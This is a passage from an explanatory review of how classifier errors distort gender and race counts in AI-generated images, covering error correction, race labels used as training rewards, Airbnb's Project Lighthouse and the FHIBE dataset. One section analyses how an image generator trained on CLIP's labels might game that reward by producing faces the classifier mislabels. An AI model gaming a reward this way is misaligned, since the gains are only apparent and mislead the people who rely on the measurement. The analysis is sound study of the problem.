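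Keeping unclear images causes a different error. CLIP labelled all of them, including pictures without people, and understated the bias of every generator. Its error was largest for SDXL, which had the most unclear images, and smallest for SD3, which had the fewest. CLIP would produce this result if its labels were more evenly mixed for unclear images than for clear ones, but three generators are too few to establish a pattern.

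Image clarity had little effect on whether BLIP-2 gave a usable answer. It labelled 64% of the clear images and 62% of the unclear ones.

A filter can also change the share of men directly. Suppose a generator makes equal numbers of men and women, and a filter keeps 90% of the men but 70% of the women. Men would then make up 56% of the remaining images, even if the classifier made no mistakes. Lyu and colleagues give one recall figure for both genders, so their results do not show how often this happened.

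Many audits leave out doubtful images without checking for this effect. *Beyond Content* (2025) has three vision-language models vote on each image and excludes any image labelled "neither" from its gender shares. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) replaced images that annotators were unsure or disagreed about with newly generated ones, until the annotators agreed on every label. The resulting shares describe only images of people whose gender is easy to judge. Auditors should report how many images they left out, as with the "unsure" people in COCO.

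### A combined detector

Lyu and colleagues built CLIP-Enhance from the parts that had worked best. It first removes images without a clear face, using the same face-detection software as FairFace. Another program, YOLOv8, then draws a box around each person. If the second-largest box is more than half the size of the largest, CLIP-Enhance discards the image, since viewers might not know which person to judge. Otherwise, it crops the image to the main person and uses CLIP to label the crop.

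Lyu and colleagues' method kept 97.5% of the clear images, removed 82.9% of the unclear ones and had the smallest average error in the model bias score, 0.74%. However, they designed it after studying the detectors' mistakes on these 6,000 images and then tested it on the same images, so it might do less well on new ones. The results are also for all the steps together, so they do not show how much the face filter, the rule about second people and the cropping each contributed.

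### How labelling errors change the share of men

Even with a perfect filter, a classifier distorts the count if it makes more mistakes on women than on men, as all seven detectors did. The share of images it labels male has two parts, the men it labels correctly and the women it labels as men:

measured male share = p × (accuracy on men) + (1 − p) × (error on women)

Here p is the true male share, meaning the share human annotators would report, and the error on women is the proportion of women labelled male. FairFace correctly labelled 98.69% of the men and 88.26% of the women, so its error on women was 11.74%. If a generator makes equal numbers of men and women, the male share measured with FairFace is 0.5 × 0.9869 + 0.5 × 0.1174, or about 55%.

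The table applies the same calculation to each detector.

| Detector | Accuracy on men | Accuracy on women | A balanced generator appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 97.5% | 90.2% | 54% male |
| CLIP-Prob | 99.7% | 94.3% | 53% male |
| CLIP-Uncertain | 96.5% | 37.4% | 80% male |
| BLIP-2 | 98.8% | 88.3% | 55% male |
| Face++ | 98.1% | 77.1% | 61% male |
| MiVOLO | 98.8% | 81.4% | 59% male |
| FairFace | 98.7% | 88.3% | 55% male |
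| CLIP-Enhance | 99.0% | 92.4% | 53% male |

How much FairFace distorts the share of men depends on the true share. If 90% of the people are men, its errors almost exactly cancel out and it labels 90% as men. If only 10% are men, it labels about 20% as men, because there are many more women to mislabel. A fixed figure, such as "the classifier overstates men by five points", would therefore be wrong for most prompts.

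The errors can also mislead an auditor looking for the fairest generator. FairFace would report 50% men for a generator whose true share is 44%, and 55% for a balanced one, so the less balanced generator would look better.

### Correcting the share

If the auditor knows the two error rates, the formula can be turned around:

p = (measured male share − error on women) / (accuracy on men − error on women)

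For a measured share of 55.2%, this gives (0.552 − 0.117) / (0.987 − 0.117), or 50%. The correction estimates the total number of men but does not identify which images have the wrong label.

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that grade other models' answers. *AuAu* (2026), an audit of authoritarian leanings in language models, uses it under the name "adjusted count".

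*On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung, 2023) applies such a correction to image generators, using a method called CLEAM (Classifier Error-Aware Measurement). Mechanical Turk workers labelled about 9,000 faces from each of two generative adversarial networks, StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin. The researchers also collected labels for about 2,000 images from Stable Diffusion. They then ran classifiers on 30 batches of 400 images, averaged the measured shares and corrected the average.

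The table shows some of the results for the share of women. The errors are percentages of the true share, so an error of 5% on a share of 64% is about three percentage points.

| Generator and classifier | Human labels | Measured | Corrected | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2, ResNet-18 | 64.2% | 61.0% | 63.8% | 4.98% | 0.62% |
| StyleGAN2, VGG-16 | 64.2% | 53.2% | 63.6% | 17.13% | 0.93% |
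| StyleSwin, ResNet-18 | 65.6% | 62.0% | 64.8% | 5.49% | 1.22% |
| Stable Diffusion ("an individual"), CLIP | 18.6% | 20.3% | 18.7% | 9.14% | 0.05% |
| Stable Diffusion ("a person"), CLIP | 54.8% | 55.6% | 54.8% | 1.49% | 0.00% |

VGG-16, an older image network, averaged 86% accuracy across men and women, but its labels made a generator whose images were 64% women look almost balanced. CLIP averaged 98.7% accuracy on Stable Diffusion's images, and its largest error was 1.7 percentage points. Switching the prompt from "an individual" to "a person" changed the share of women by 36 points, so the wording of the prompt mattered far more for these images than the classifier did.

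For StyleGAN2 images classified by ResNet-18, the uncorrected 95% confidence interval ran from 60.2% to 61.8%, which excludes the true share. The corrected interval, from 62.9% to 64.6%, includes it. Using more images would only have narrowed the uncorrected interval around the wrong value.

The 0.05% error for "an individual" may be too low. CLIP's published accuracy was 99.8% on women and 97.5% on men. With these rates, the formula would turn 20.3% into 18.3%, not 18.7%, leaving an error of nearly 2%. That would still be a large improvement on 9.14%.

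Teo and colleagues argue that classifier errors cast doubt on earlier claims of progress. One method for making generators fairer had reported an improvement of 2.35% in a fairness measure, less than half of the smallest error they found with the same kind of classifier. This comparison is imperfect because errors that affect both generators in the same way partly cancel out. If the error rates are the same for both, the classifier shrinks the difference between their gender shares but cannot reverse it. It can still make the less balanced generator look closer to 50%, as in the FairFace example.

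### When the correction fails

The correction divides by the classifier's accuracy on men minus its error rate on women. If a classifier labels men and women "male" equally often, this difference is zero and its labels contain no information about the share of men. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore assumes that performance is better than random guessing. When the difference is only slightly above zero, the correction becomes unstable and its margin of error can grow sharply, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026). For FairFace the difference is 0.87, so the correction barely magnifies random errors. For CLIP-Uncertain it is 0.34, so an error of one point in the measured share becomes an error of about three points in the corrected share.

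The correction can produce impossible results when the sample is small. If a prompt gives 20 images, all of women, FairFace would label two or three of them male on average. The corrected share of men is below zero if it labels two or fewer male, which would happen more than half the time. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the correction to compare scientific reviews, replaces such values with zero. Doing this for many prompts and averaging the results would overstate the share of men, because it would remove only the negative errors. Correcting one total for many images is better than correcting each prompt separately.

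The error rates must also apply to the images being counted. If FairFace's accuracy on women rose to 95% for a newer generator, it would label 52% of a balanced set as men. An auditor who corrected this with the old rates would get 46%, further from the true 50% than the uncorrected figure. The rates could differ between prompts too. If a classifier relies partly on clothing, it may mislabel women more often in images of firefighters than in images of nurses, and one overall correction would be wrong for both.

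Teo and colleagues estimated error rates from real photographs and report that these were close to the rates on generated images. Their test favoured a close match, because the two adversarial networks were trained on celebrity portraits and the Stable Diffusion prompts specified a face. The rates may not carry over as well to full scenes like those in Lyu and colleagues' set. For such scenes, an auditor would do better to label a random sample of the generated images and measure the error rates on it.

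That sample has to be large enough, since uncertainty in the error rates carries over to the corrected share. *AuAu* accounted for this uncertainty by repeatedly resampling both the data being measured and the human-labelled data, and recalculating the result each time. The formula has no term for unclear images, so the auditor has to remove them first or count them as a third category.

### Earlier claims of 98% and 99% agreement

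*DALL-Eval* (Cho, Zala and Bansal, 2022) reports that BLIP-2 matched one human expert's gender label for 99.2% of generated images. The expert skipped any image where gender could not reasonably be determined, so the figure excludes the kind of image that caused many of the errors in Lyu and colleagues' test. For example, if the expert skipped 125 of 1,000 images, 99.2% agreement would mean seven mismatches among the other 875, but a classifier that labelled all 1,000 would also produce 125 labels that nobody had checked.

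The same version of *DALL-Eval* reports that BLIP-2 matched only 82.38% of the gender labels in Adience, a set of real photographs, and CLIP only 65.83%. Generated people may be easier to classify. *Beyond the Prompt* reports no androgynous figures among its 15,000 images and describes the generated people as having strongly marked sex characteristics. High agreement on such images is weak evidence of how well a classifier would do on photographs of real people.

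Seshadri and colleagues' claim of 98% has a stronger basis. Seven people labelled 200 training and generated images, with the option to answer "unsure". Krippendorff's alpha was 0.948, and CLIP matched the majority label for 98% of the images. Lyu and colleagues report almost the same accuracy for CLIP-Prob, 98.2%, although they present their results as contradicting this claim. Both studies suggest that CLIP classifies clear images well. The bias score had a large error because the filter kept so few images.

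A detector with high overall agreement can still mislabel one gender more often than the other. On 200 images, 98% agreement means four mismatches. If 50 of the images showed women and all four mismatches were women labelled as men, the detector would be 92% accurate on women and would label 54% of the images from a gender-balanced generator as male. Reporting the error rates for men and women separately would add one line to a paper and let readers correct the estimated gender split.

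Newer models make fewer classification errors. For *BiasIG* (2026), ten annotators checked 1,000 generated images. CLIP matched 87.2% of their labels for sex and BLIP-2 matched 97.4%, while InternVL and MiniCPM-V-2.5, which are newer vision-language models, matched all of them. The sample had a set mix of races, sexes and ages, and the annotators judged only the main person in each image, so these results may not hold for crowds or hidden faces.

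Some audits still rely on very small checks. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) used DeepFace, an open-source face analysis program, to label 8,100 generated images, and DeepFace labelled 76.4% of them male. One of the researchers checked 50 images and agreed with DeepFace on 48. The paper acknowledges that this check is weak but argues that only an implausibly large error could explain the result. The formula supports this, because even if DeepFace labelled every man correctly, it would have to label more than half of the women as men to make a balanced generator appear 76.4% male.

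The exact share of men is less certain. If both mismatches were women labelled as men, and the sample had about the same mix as the full set, roughly one woman in seven would have been mislabelled and the true male share would be about 72%. An error of that size would not change the conclusion that the generators produce more men than women, but it could change which of two similar generators appears more balanced.

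The human check for *EquiSteer* (2026), a method for making generators' output more balanced, had a more useful design. Two annotators labelled 600 images without seeing CLIP's labels, so the researchers could compare the annotators with each other as well as with CLIP. They also set out to test whether the mismatches pushed the reported gap between groups in one direction, which can't be tested with a single agreement figure.

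## Race in generated images and in training rewards

A generated person has no self-identified race, so annotators and classifiers can only be right or wrong about perceived race. Researchers sometimes treat the race requested in the prompt as the correct label, but the generator may have drawn a person who appears to be of a different race.

### Two studies with very different agreement

In *SynPain*, Taati, Muzammil and colleagues (2025) used the image generator Ideogram 2.0 to make 5,355 pairs of portraits for testing software that detects pain. The portraits show about equal numbers of Black, White, Middle Eastern, South Asian and East Asian people. Two annotators agreed on perceived race with a kappa of 0.92. One annotator's labels matched the race in the prompt for 93.0% of the pictures, and the other's for 90.5%.

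Agreement on race was much lower in *Depictions of Depression in Generative AI Video Models* (Flathers, Smith and colleagues, 2026). Two of the researchers labelled 100 short videos from Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator. Their kappa was 1.00 for gender but 0.53 for race, so the researchers left race out of the analysis.

The prompts probably explain part of the gap. Taati and colleagues named the race, usually through a nationality such as "Nigerian" or "Dutch". Flathers and colleagues gave Sora 2 only the word "Depression", which left the race unspecified. A generator given a nationality is likely to draw someone who looks typical of it, which makes the race easier to label.

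Some portraits meant to show different people also look alike. Two pictures of the same invented person had a median facial similarity score of 0.72, yet 5.7% of the pairs of supposedly different East Asian women scored above 0.8. Taati and colleagues suggest that this happened because they used only nine East Asian nationalities, compared with 43 for White people.

However, the studies differ in other ways that would also affect agreement. The portraits face the camera, and the researchers told the generator to avoid hats, glasses and scarves and removed pictures with visible flaws. Their list omits Latino, a category that caused much of the disagreement in earlier studies. The people in the videos usually looked down, often wore hoodies and mostly appeared in dim rooms. Flathers and colleagues told coders to include people even if only their hands or the back of their head was visible.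 The coders could write any race or "Unclear", so they could disagree about whether they had seen enough to judge.

The raw agreement that a kappa represents also depends on the mix of races. With five equally common categories, a kappa of 0.92 means that two annotators agree on about 94% of pictures, and 0.53 means about 62%. But if both coders had called 80% of the people in the videos White and the rest Black, a kappa of 0.53 would mean 85% agreement. The gap in raw agreement could be about 9 points or more than 30, depending on the mix. Isolating the effect of the prompt would require the same annotators to label pictures from one generator, made with and without a race in the prompt, using one list of categories.

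The SynPAIN figures also show that the prompt is not always a reliable reference. The annotators agreed with each other on about 94% of the pictures, but each matched the prompt less often. They must therefore have given the same label as each other, but a different one from the prompt, to roughly 3% to 5% of the pictures, compared with less than 1% if their errors had been independent. For most of these pictures, the most likely explanation is that the generator drew someone who did not look like the requested race.

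### Classifiers scored against the prompt

In *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön (2026) also took their correct labels from prompts. Their method sets the race and gender of each person in a generated group separately, and they needed a classifier to measure the result. To test three candidate classifiers, they prompted FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large for groups whose members all had the same race and gender, such as "a group of three Black women". They kept the images in which a face detector found the requested number of people, which left 1,832 faces.

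| Classifier | Correct race | Correct gender | Race answers outside the four categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 95.7% | 99.7% | 2.5% |
| CLIP | 95.3% | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| DeepFace | 87.7% | 92.7% | 7.5% |

This check used no human labels, so "correct" means that the classifier's answer matched the request. A classifier that matched human perception perfectly would be marked wrong whenever the generated person did not look like the requested race. CLIP may also have had an advantage, because both generators process the prompt partly with CLIP's text encoder. The generator and the classifier could therefore associate the same appearance with the word "Indian", even if people do not.

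The face filter could also have raised the scores. Taati and colleagues found that a commercial program, FaceReader, failed to detect a face in 11.4% of their pictures of Black people and 1.0% of their pictures of White people. If the detector in this test had a similar weakness, it would have removed some of the harder images before classification.

The four categories were White, Black, Asian and Indian. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön left out Latino and Middle Eastern because earlier studies had found that classifiers often confuse them with other groups. When FairFace or DeepFace answered Latino or Middle Eastern, the researchers recorded an abstention. CLIP could choose only among the four categories, so it never abstained.

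The paper does not specify whether abstentions count as errors. If they don't, FairFace gave the requested race for 93.3% of all faces and DeepFace for 81.1%. If they do, FairFace was right for 98.2% of the faces it gave one of the four labels, and DeepFace for 94.8%. The paper gives no scores with the two categories restored, but removing them probably had a larger effect than these differences suggest, because the generator was not asked to draw any of the people in the test as Latino or Middle Eastern.

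*Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) tested CLIP on real FairFace photographs with the same four categories plus Latino. CLIP labelled 212 of 500 White faces Latino and matched only 51.6% of the White labels. If it had labelled those 212 faces White, it would have matched 94%. Leaving out a category can therefore turn a poor score into a good one without any improvement in the classifier.

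The choice of race categories can also distort a count. When Onoda and colleagues generated pictures of people in 200 occupations with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FairFace labelled 24% of the people Latino. An audit with only the other four categories would either drop these people or count them under another race.

### How a classifier becomes a reward

Auditors use classifiers to count the people in generated images. Developers can also use classifiers to change what an image generator produces. In reinforcement learning, a program gives each of a model's outputs a score, called a reward, and adjusts the model to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely.

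Onoda and colleagues used CLIP's race labels as the reward. They gave the generator 1,080 prompts that asked for a person's face without mentioning race, and it made 16 images at a time for each prompt. To save time, they generated these images in 10 steps instead of the 28 used for the final test. Face detectors can fail on such rough images, so they chose CLIP, which can label a whole picture.

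For each race, CLIP's representations of six to eight phrases, such as "a photo of a Caucasian person" and "a portrait of a European face", were averaged. CLIP was then used to measure how close each image was to each of the five averages, and a standard formula converted these measurements into a probability for each race, with the five adding up to 1.

Adding the five probabilities would give every image the same reward. The researchers therefore scored sets of images. For each race, they took the highest probability that any image in the set achieved, then added these maximums:

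score of a set = sum over races of (highest probability of that race in the set)

An image earns credit for a race only if it raises the maximum for that race. Here is a made-up example with three images and three races:

| Image | White | Black | Latino | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.55 |

The set's score is 0.80 + 0.60 + 0.25 = 1.65. Without image 1, the highest White probability would fall from 0.80 to 0.70, so its reward is 0.10. Without image 3, the highest Black probability would fall from 0.60 to 0.05, so its reward is 0.55. The generator therefore learns most from the image that differs from the others.

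With 16 images per prompt, the program compares each image with every set of four others and averages the credit. It then subtracts a baseline, puts the credits for all five races on a similar scale, and adds them up. Training makes images with above-average totals more likely, and a penalty limits how far the model moves from the original generator.

If every image clearly showed one race, a race with a share q of the generator's output would appear in a set of five images with probability 1 − (1 − q)^5. The sum of these probabilities over the five races is highest when all five are equally common. Increasing a group's share also raises the reward much more when the group is rare. In the occupation pictures made before training, FairFace labelled 3.4% of the people Black and 56.6% White. At those shares, one more percentage point of Black people would raise the expected score about 25 times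 as much as one more point of White people.

The reward depends on how well CLIP recognises each race. On 2,500 real FairFace photographs, CLIP's balanced accuracy was 0.767 (the average, over the five races, of the share of faces it labelled correctly). The FairFace classifier scored 0.805, but only on the 2,345 photographs in which a detector found a face. It scores 0.755 if the remaining photographs count as errors. Most of CLIP's shortfall came from White faces. On the other four races, CLIP averaged about 83%, compared with about 80% for the FairFace classifier.

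Both scores use crowd labels from the FairFace dataset as the reference, and Onoda and colleagues used other photographs from that dataset to help choose CLIP's phrases. Neither score measures how often CLIP agrees with people about generated faces, which are the only faces it rewards.

### Checking one classifier with two others

After training, Onoda and colleagues generated 16 pictures for each of the 200 occupations and labelled them with CLIP and two classifiers not used in training, FairFace and the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL. The table shows a balance score that is 1 when all five races are equally common and 0 when everyone has the same race.

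| Source of the labels | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, used as the reward | 0.423 | 0.659 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.286 | 0.644 |
| FairFace | 0.494 | 0.771 |
| Only images with the same label from all three | 0.284 | 0.695 |

The Qwen2.5-VL and FairFace rows improved, which is good evidence that the generator did more than exploit a peculiarity of CLIP. In one training run, the share FairFace classified as White fell from 57% to 27%, while the share classified as Black rose from 3% to 8%, Asian from 10% to 19%, Indian from 6% to 14% and Latino from 24% to 31%.

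The last row is a second way of scoring the finished images, not another reward. Onoda and colleagues take it as evidence that the gains do not come from images on which the classifiers disagree. But this scoring leaves out many of the images an auditor would want to check. All three classifiers agreed on 53% to 80% of the faces that FairFace labelled White, Black or Asian, but on only 14% to 26% of those it labelled Indian or Latino. If the rates were 65% for each of the first three groups and 20% for each of the other two, even a perfectly balanced generator would score only about 0.71 on the images where all three classifiers agree.

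The classifiers disagreed much more on the occupation pictures than on faces generated with a requested race. On the 1,832 requested-race faces from Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön, Krippendorff's alpha for race was 0.94 across three classifiers, and every pair had a kappa of at least 0.85. On the occupation pictures made before training, pairwise kappas were only 0.37 to 0.45. Both tests used CLIP and FairFace, so most of the difference must come from the pictures and the categories. As with the human annotators, agreement was high when the prompt named a race and the list had no Latino category, and low when the prompt left race open. High agreement on requested-race faces is therefore weak evidence that classifiers will agree on the faces in an ordinary audit.

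After training, the kappas rose to between 0.49 and 0.56. Onoda and colleagues conclude that training on CLIP's labels did not make the classifiers disagree more. However, kappa tends to rise when the categories are used more evenly, so the classifiers' raw agreement may not have improved. If chance agreement is estimated from FairFace's shares, they matched on about 62% to 67% of the images before training and 61% to 66% afterwards.

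Comparing classifiers can reveal an error that only one of them makes, but not an error they all share. For example, if all three label a face Black and most people would call it Latino, the comparison won't reveal the error.

### Whether people would see more diversity

A generator trained on a classifier's labels learns to produce images that the classifier gives the rewarded label. CLIP labelled two fifths of the White faces in the FairFace test as Latino, so a generator could earn the "Latino" reward with faces that most people would call White. Small changes to a face might be enough. The penalty for moving away from the original model favours such changes, although removing the penalty in one run hardly affected the results.

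An experiment by Onoda and colleagues may be an example of this problem. When they increased the set size from 5 to 13 images, the balance score measured with CLIP, which supplied the reward, rose from 0.664 to 0.703. The score fell from 0.642 to 0.629 when measured with Qwen2.5-VL, and from 0.773 to 0.759 with FairFace. These were single runs, and the two declines are small enough to be chance, but the researchers kept the smaller sets.

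A user might also notice less change than the overall balance suggests. FairFace detected an average of 3.3 of the five races in each set of 16 pictures for one occupation before training, and 3.7 afterwards. If every occupation had the trained generator's overall mix, the average would be about 4.6. Much of the new balance must therefore come from differences between occupations, with some jobs showing mostly people of one race and other jobs mostly people of another. All five races appeared in 19% of the sets, compared with 86% expected from a perfectly balanced generator.

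The improvement also depended on the prompt's wording. When the prompt asked for "a professional headshot of" someone in an occupation, the balance score from FairFace's labels rose only from 0.332 to 0.448. In *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2026), Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues similarly found ordinary-sounding prompts that still produced skewed results from two generators that other researchers had tried to debias.

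Onoda and colleagues left human evaluation of the images to future work. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön ran a human study with 65 completed sessions. Participants saw two images of the same scene and chose which showed more diversity in race and gender. They favoured the new method over each of five alternatives in 88% to 91% of the judgements, with ties counted as half. Participants largely agreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.73).

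This shows that people can see the kind of diversity that FairFace measures, but it does not test a training reward. The method changes each person while the generator is drawing the image. It does not repeatedly adjust the generator to raise a classifier's score, so it has far less opportunity to exploit the classifier's errors. The participants also compared diversity without labelling anyone's race, so their answers cannot show whether they saw the same races that FairFace assigned.

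To test a reward, annotators would need to label pictures the generator made before and after training, without knowing which were which. Suppose CLIP labels 20 of 100 people Latino before training and 30 afterwards. If annotators label 15 people Latino both times, the increase exists only in CLIP's labels. An auditor who wanted to correct CLIP's count would have to measure its error rates on pictures made after training, because training the generator could have changed them.

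## Airbnb and FHIBE: perception or self-report as the reference

With photographs of real people, unlike generated images, researchers can sometimes choose whether to use viewers' perceptions or the subjects' self-reports as the reference. The home-rental company Airbnb uses the perceptions of outside viewers to study discrimination against its guests. For FHIBE (Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark), a dataset for testing computer vision systems, Sony AI uses self-reports from the people pictured.

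### Why Airbnb asks outsiders

Airbnb launched Project Lighthouse in 2020, after Black travellers had described hosts turning them away. The project compares how often guests of different perceived races in the United States manage to book a stay. On the help page *How does Airbnb use data to work against racial discrimination?*, Airbnb explains that discrimination "is based on perception, regardless of whether that perception is accurate". A host who turns a guest away because they perceive her as Black has discriminated against her as a Black person, even if she identifies as Latina. Sorting guests by self-identification would wrongly count that refusal under Latina guests.

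Basu, Berman and colleagues (2022) describe the method in *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data*. Annotators see a guest's profile photo and first name, which hosts also used to see when deciding on a request. The name matters because earlier research had found that Americans infer race from first names.

The annotators work for an outside company under a confidentiality agreement. For each guest, one annotator picks a race from a fixed list for the most prominent person in the photo. Annotators must be based in the United States. The company may not use software to choose labels or tell the annotators that they are working for Airbnb. Basu and colleagues ruled out face classifiers because they wanted civil rights and privacy groups to examine such software first. They also found that a common method of estimating race from surnames and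 addresses was not accurate enough.

### Separating the labels from the accounts

A leaked list of users' perceived races could help someone target them, so Airbnb tries to prevent anyone, including its own staff, from learning a particular guest's label. A data scientist first makes a table with one row per guest, showing how many requests hosts accepted and rejected. An unusual history could identify someone, so software blurs the numbers until each row is identical to at least k − 1 others, a property called k-anonymity. For example, if one guest had one acceptance and one rejection, and another had one acceptance and two rejections, both rows would show one acceptance and 1.5 rejections. The software drops rows that are too unusual to blur.

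Airbnb also replaces the account number in each row with a random number. It puts the photo, first name and random number in a separate file, encrypted so that only the outside company can read it. The company returns each random number with a race label, and Airbnb adds the labels to the blurred table. Airbnb keeps no record of which random number belongs to which account.

If all the guests with the same blurred history have the label "white", anyone who knows a guest's history can still work out that guest's label. In such groups, the software changes a label at random so that at least two races appear, then deletes the random numbers it used.

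Basu and colleagues simulated how much these anonymisation steps reduce accuracy. They modelled a change to the website that narrowed the gap between two groups of guests by one percentage point. With k = 5, a value they considered suitable, the measured improvement was on average 3.4% too small, and with k = 100 it was 11.3% too small. The simulation assigned guests to groups at random instead of having anyone label them, so it doesn't include the effect of annotators' mistakes.

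### What the bookings show

In *A six-year update on Airbnb's work to fight discrimination* (2022), Airbnb reported results from a random sample of 750,000 reservation requests made in 2021. Bookings succeeded for 94.1% of requests by guests perceived as white and 91.4% of those by guests perceived as Black. Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024) adds rates for 2023:

| Perceived race | 2021 | 2023 |
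|---|---|---|
| White | 94.1% | 96.2% |
| Asian | 93.4% | 95.7% |
| Latino/Hispanic | 93.4% | 95.8% |
| Other or unknown | 93.2% | 95.8% |
| Black | 91.4% | 94.8% |

The Black–white gap fell from 2.7 to 1.4 percentage points. Airbnb attributes this partly to letting more guests use Instant Book, which confirms a reservation without the host's approval, and to making pending requests more prominent so that hosts left fewer unanswered.

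The relative gap shrank much less. In 2021, bookings failed 8.6% of the time for Black guests and 5.9% for white guests, so failure was 46% more likely for Black guests. In 2023, the rates were 5.2% and 3.8%, so it was still 37% more likely.

The 2021 figure for Latino guests is uncertain. The 2022 announcement gives 94.4%, which would be higher than the figure for white guests, but the later update and Fortune's *Airbnb discrimination study finds evidence of racial bias* (2022) give 93.4%, which would be lower.

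### Whether the annotators see what hosts see

Since about 2018, hosts have seen a guest's photo only after accepting the reservation. Annotators in the 2021 study knew more than hosts did when deciding whether to accept a guest. If a guest named Emily looks Black in her photo, an annotator would probably label her Black, but a host who saw only her name might have assumed she was white. Her booking would then count towards the success rate of Black guests, even though the host believed she was white. If hosts discriminate by name, the measured gap understates how much worse they treat guests they believe to be Black. Labels based on the first name alone would better match what hosts perceive when they decide.

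Airbnb estimates that hiding the photos removed about a fifth of the Black–white gap at the time. The photos had therefore influenced some hosts, but most of the gap had other causes.

Some of those causes may not involve a host's decision. The published success rates combine requests that need a host's approval with Instant Book reservations, which make up the majority. Suppose hosts approve 80% of requests regardless of race, and every Instant Book reservation succeeds. If white guests use Instant Book for 70.5% of their reservations and Black guests for 57%, the success rates are 94.1% and 91.4%, the same as the published figures. The published gap could therefore exist even if hosts treated every request equally.

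Airbnb has not published these shares, but its findings suggest that Instant Book use may differ by perceived race. Some hosts offered Instant Book only to guests whose previous hosts had all recommended them, and guests perceived as Black had fewer reviews than those perceived as white. Perceived race could still affect who qualifies, because hosts see a guest's photo before they write a review. A separate approval rate for booking requests would show how much of the gap arises when hosts decide whether to accept a guest.

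The annotators may also differ demographically from the hosts. Airbnb requires annotators to be based in the United States but sets no requirements for their race, age or region. This probably matters little for the Black–white gap, because Feliciano and Harris both found that annotators' own race hardly affected whom they labelled Black. It could matter more for guests who look Latino to some people and white to others.

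Airbnb cannot calculate human–human agreement because only one annotator labels each guest. However, the outside company returns an annotator identifier with each label. If it assigns guests to annotators at random, Airbnb could check whether some annotators choose "Black" much more often than others. Basu and colleagues planned to test how removing the first name or using several annotators would affect the labels.

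### What mislabelling does to the gap

Suppose that the right label is the race a host would perceive. If annotators confuse only Black and white guests, and their mistakes have nothing to do with how hosts treat those guests, the measured gap is smaller than the true one:

measured gap = true gap × (share of "Black" labels that are right + share of "white" labels that are right − 1)

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 guests, hosts would see 900 as white and 100 as Black. If annotators label 1% of the white guests Black and 5% of the Black guests white, they produce 104 "Black" labels, of which 95 are right (91.3%), and 896 "white" labels, of which 891 are right (99.4%). The measured gap between the two groups would be about 91% of the true one, so a true gap of 3.0 points would appear as 2.7.

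Most of the shrinkage comes from the nine white guests labelled Black, because the group labelled Black is smaller and they make up a much larger share of it. Such mistakes may be rarer in practice, since Feliciano's students almost never labelled a white dater Black. The students confused Latino and white daters more often, so mislabelling could hide more of the difference between Latino and white guests.

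Labeling mistakes can also make the gap look larger. If annotators label only the most typical-looking Black guests "Black", and hosts treat those guests worst, the measured gap will be larger than the average gap for all guests whom hosts see as Black.

Mislabelling is unlikely to explain why the measured gap fell from 2.7 points in 2021 to 1.4 in 2023. If the true gap had not changed and the 2021 labels were all correct, random errors could have caused this fall only if almost half of the "Black" labels in 2023 were wrong.

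### What people in FHIBE report about themselves

In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) introduced FHIBE, a dataset of 10,318 pictures of 1,981 adults from 81 countries and areas. The people pictured supplied their own demographic labels. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues argue that guessing someone's race or gender from a picture can entrench stereotypes, cause psychological harm if the guess is wrong, and make research less valid.

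Participants reported their ancestry and pronouns, not their race or gender identity. For ancestry, they chose one or more of five world regions and could also name subregions. Xiang and colleagues consider ancestry more stable than race, whose categories differ between countries. They asked for pronouns because people often share these publicly, while gender identity can be sensitive information.

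An auditor therefore can't use FHIBE to check race labels directly. A Black American might choose Africa, the Americas or both, and a white South African might choose Africa, Europe or both. Pronouns can't substitute for gender identity either, since a non-binary person may use "she" or "he".

Participants also reported their age, nationality, hair, eye colour and what they were doing in each picture. They chose their natural skin tone, and their skin tone as it appeared in the picture, from six colours.

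Annotators marked 33 points on the face and body, drew a box around the face, outlined up to 28 kinds of region such as hair and clothing, and recorded whether the head was turned or tilted. Hutiri and Hoag (2025) report in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Crowdwork Sheet* that quality checkers could suggest different labels for visible attributes such as hairstyle and apparent skin tone. They could not change someone's ancestry, pronouns, age or natural skin tone. Xiang and colleagues write that the dataset keeps the original self-report even when a checker disagreed with it.

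### Consent, pay and false submissions

Everyone pictured in FHIBE signed a consent form that explained how Sony would use and share their data. They can withdraw at any time and keep their pay, and Sony has promised to replace withdrawn pictures where possible. Software painted over bystanders who had not consented, and people then checked the results. Users may not try to identify anyone, and they may only train AI systems on the pictures to develop ways of detecting or reducing bias.

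Sony required the companies that recruited participants to pay at least the local minimum wage. The median payment to people who supplied pictures was 12 times that. Sony collected 28,703 pictures for almost $308,500 and spent about $450,000 more on quality checks, legal services and a data platform. The total comes to about $74 for each picture in the final dataset, not counting the time of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers.

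The pay may also have encouraged people to submit pictures of someone else, because recruiters offered more for groups that were hard to find, such as older people. Xiang and colleagues removed 3,848 suspicious pictures. They then searched online for pictures of 400 of the remaining 2,017 people and found 14 of them (3.5%), whom they also removed. At that rate, pictures of about 55 of the people still in the dataset would be online too.

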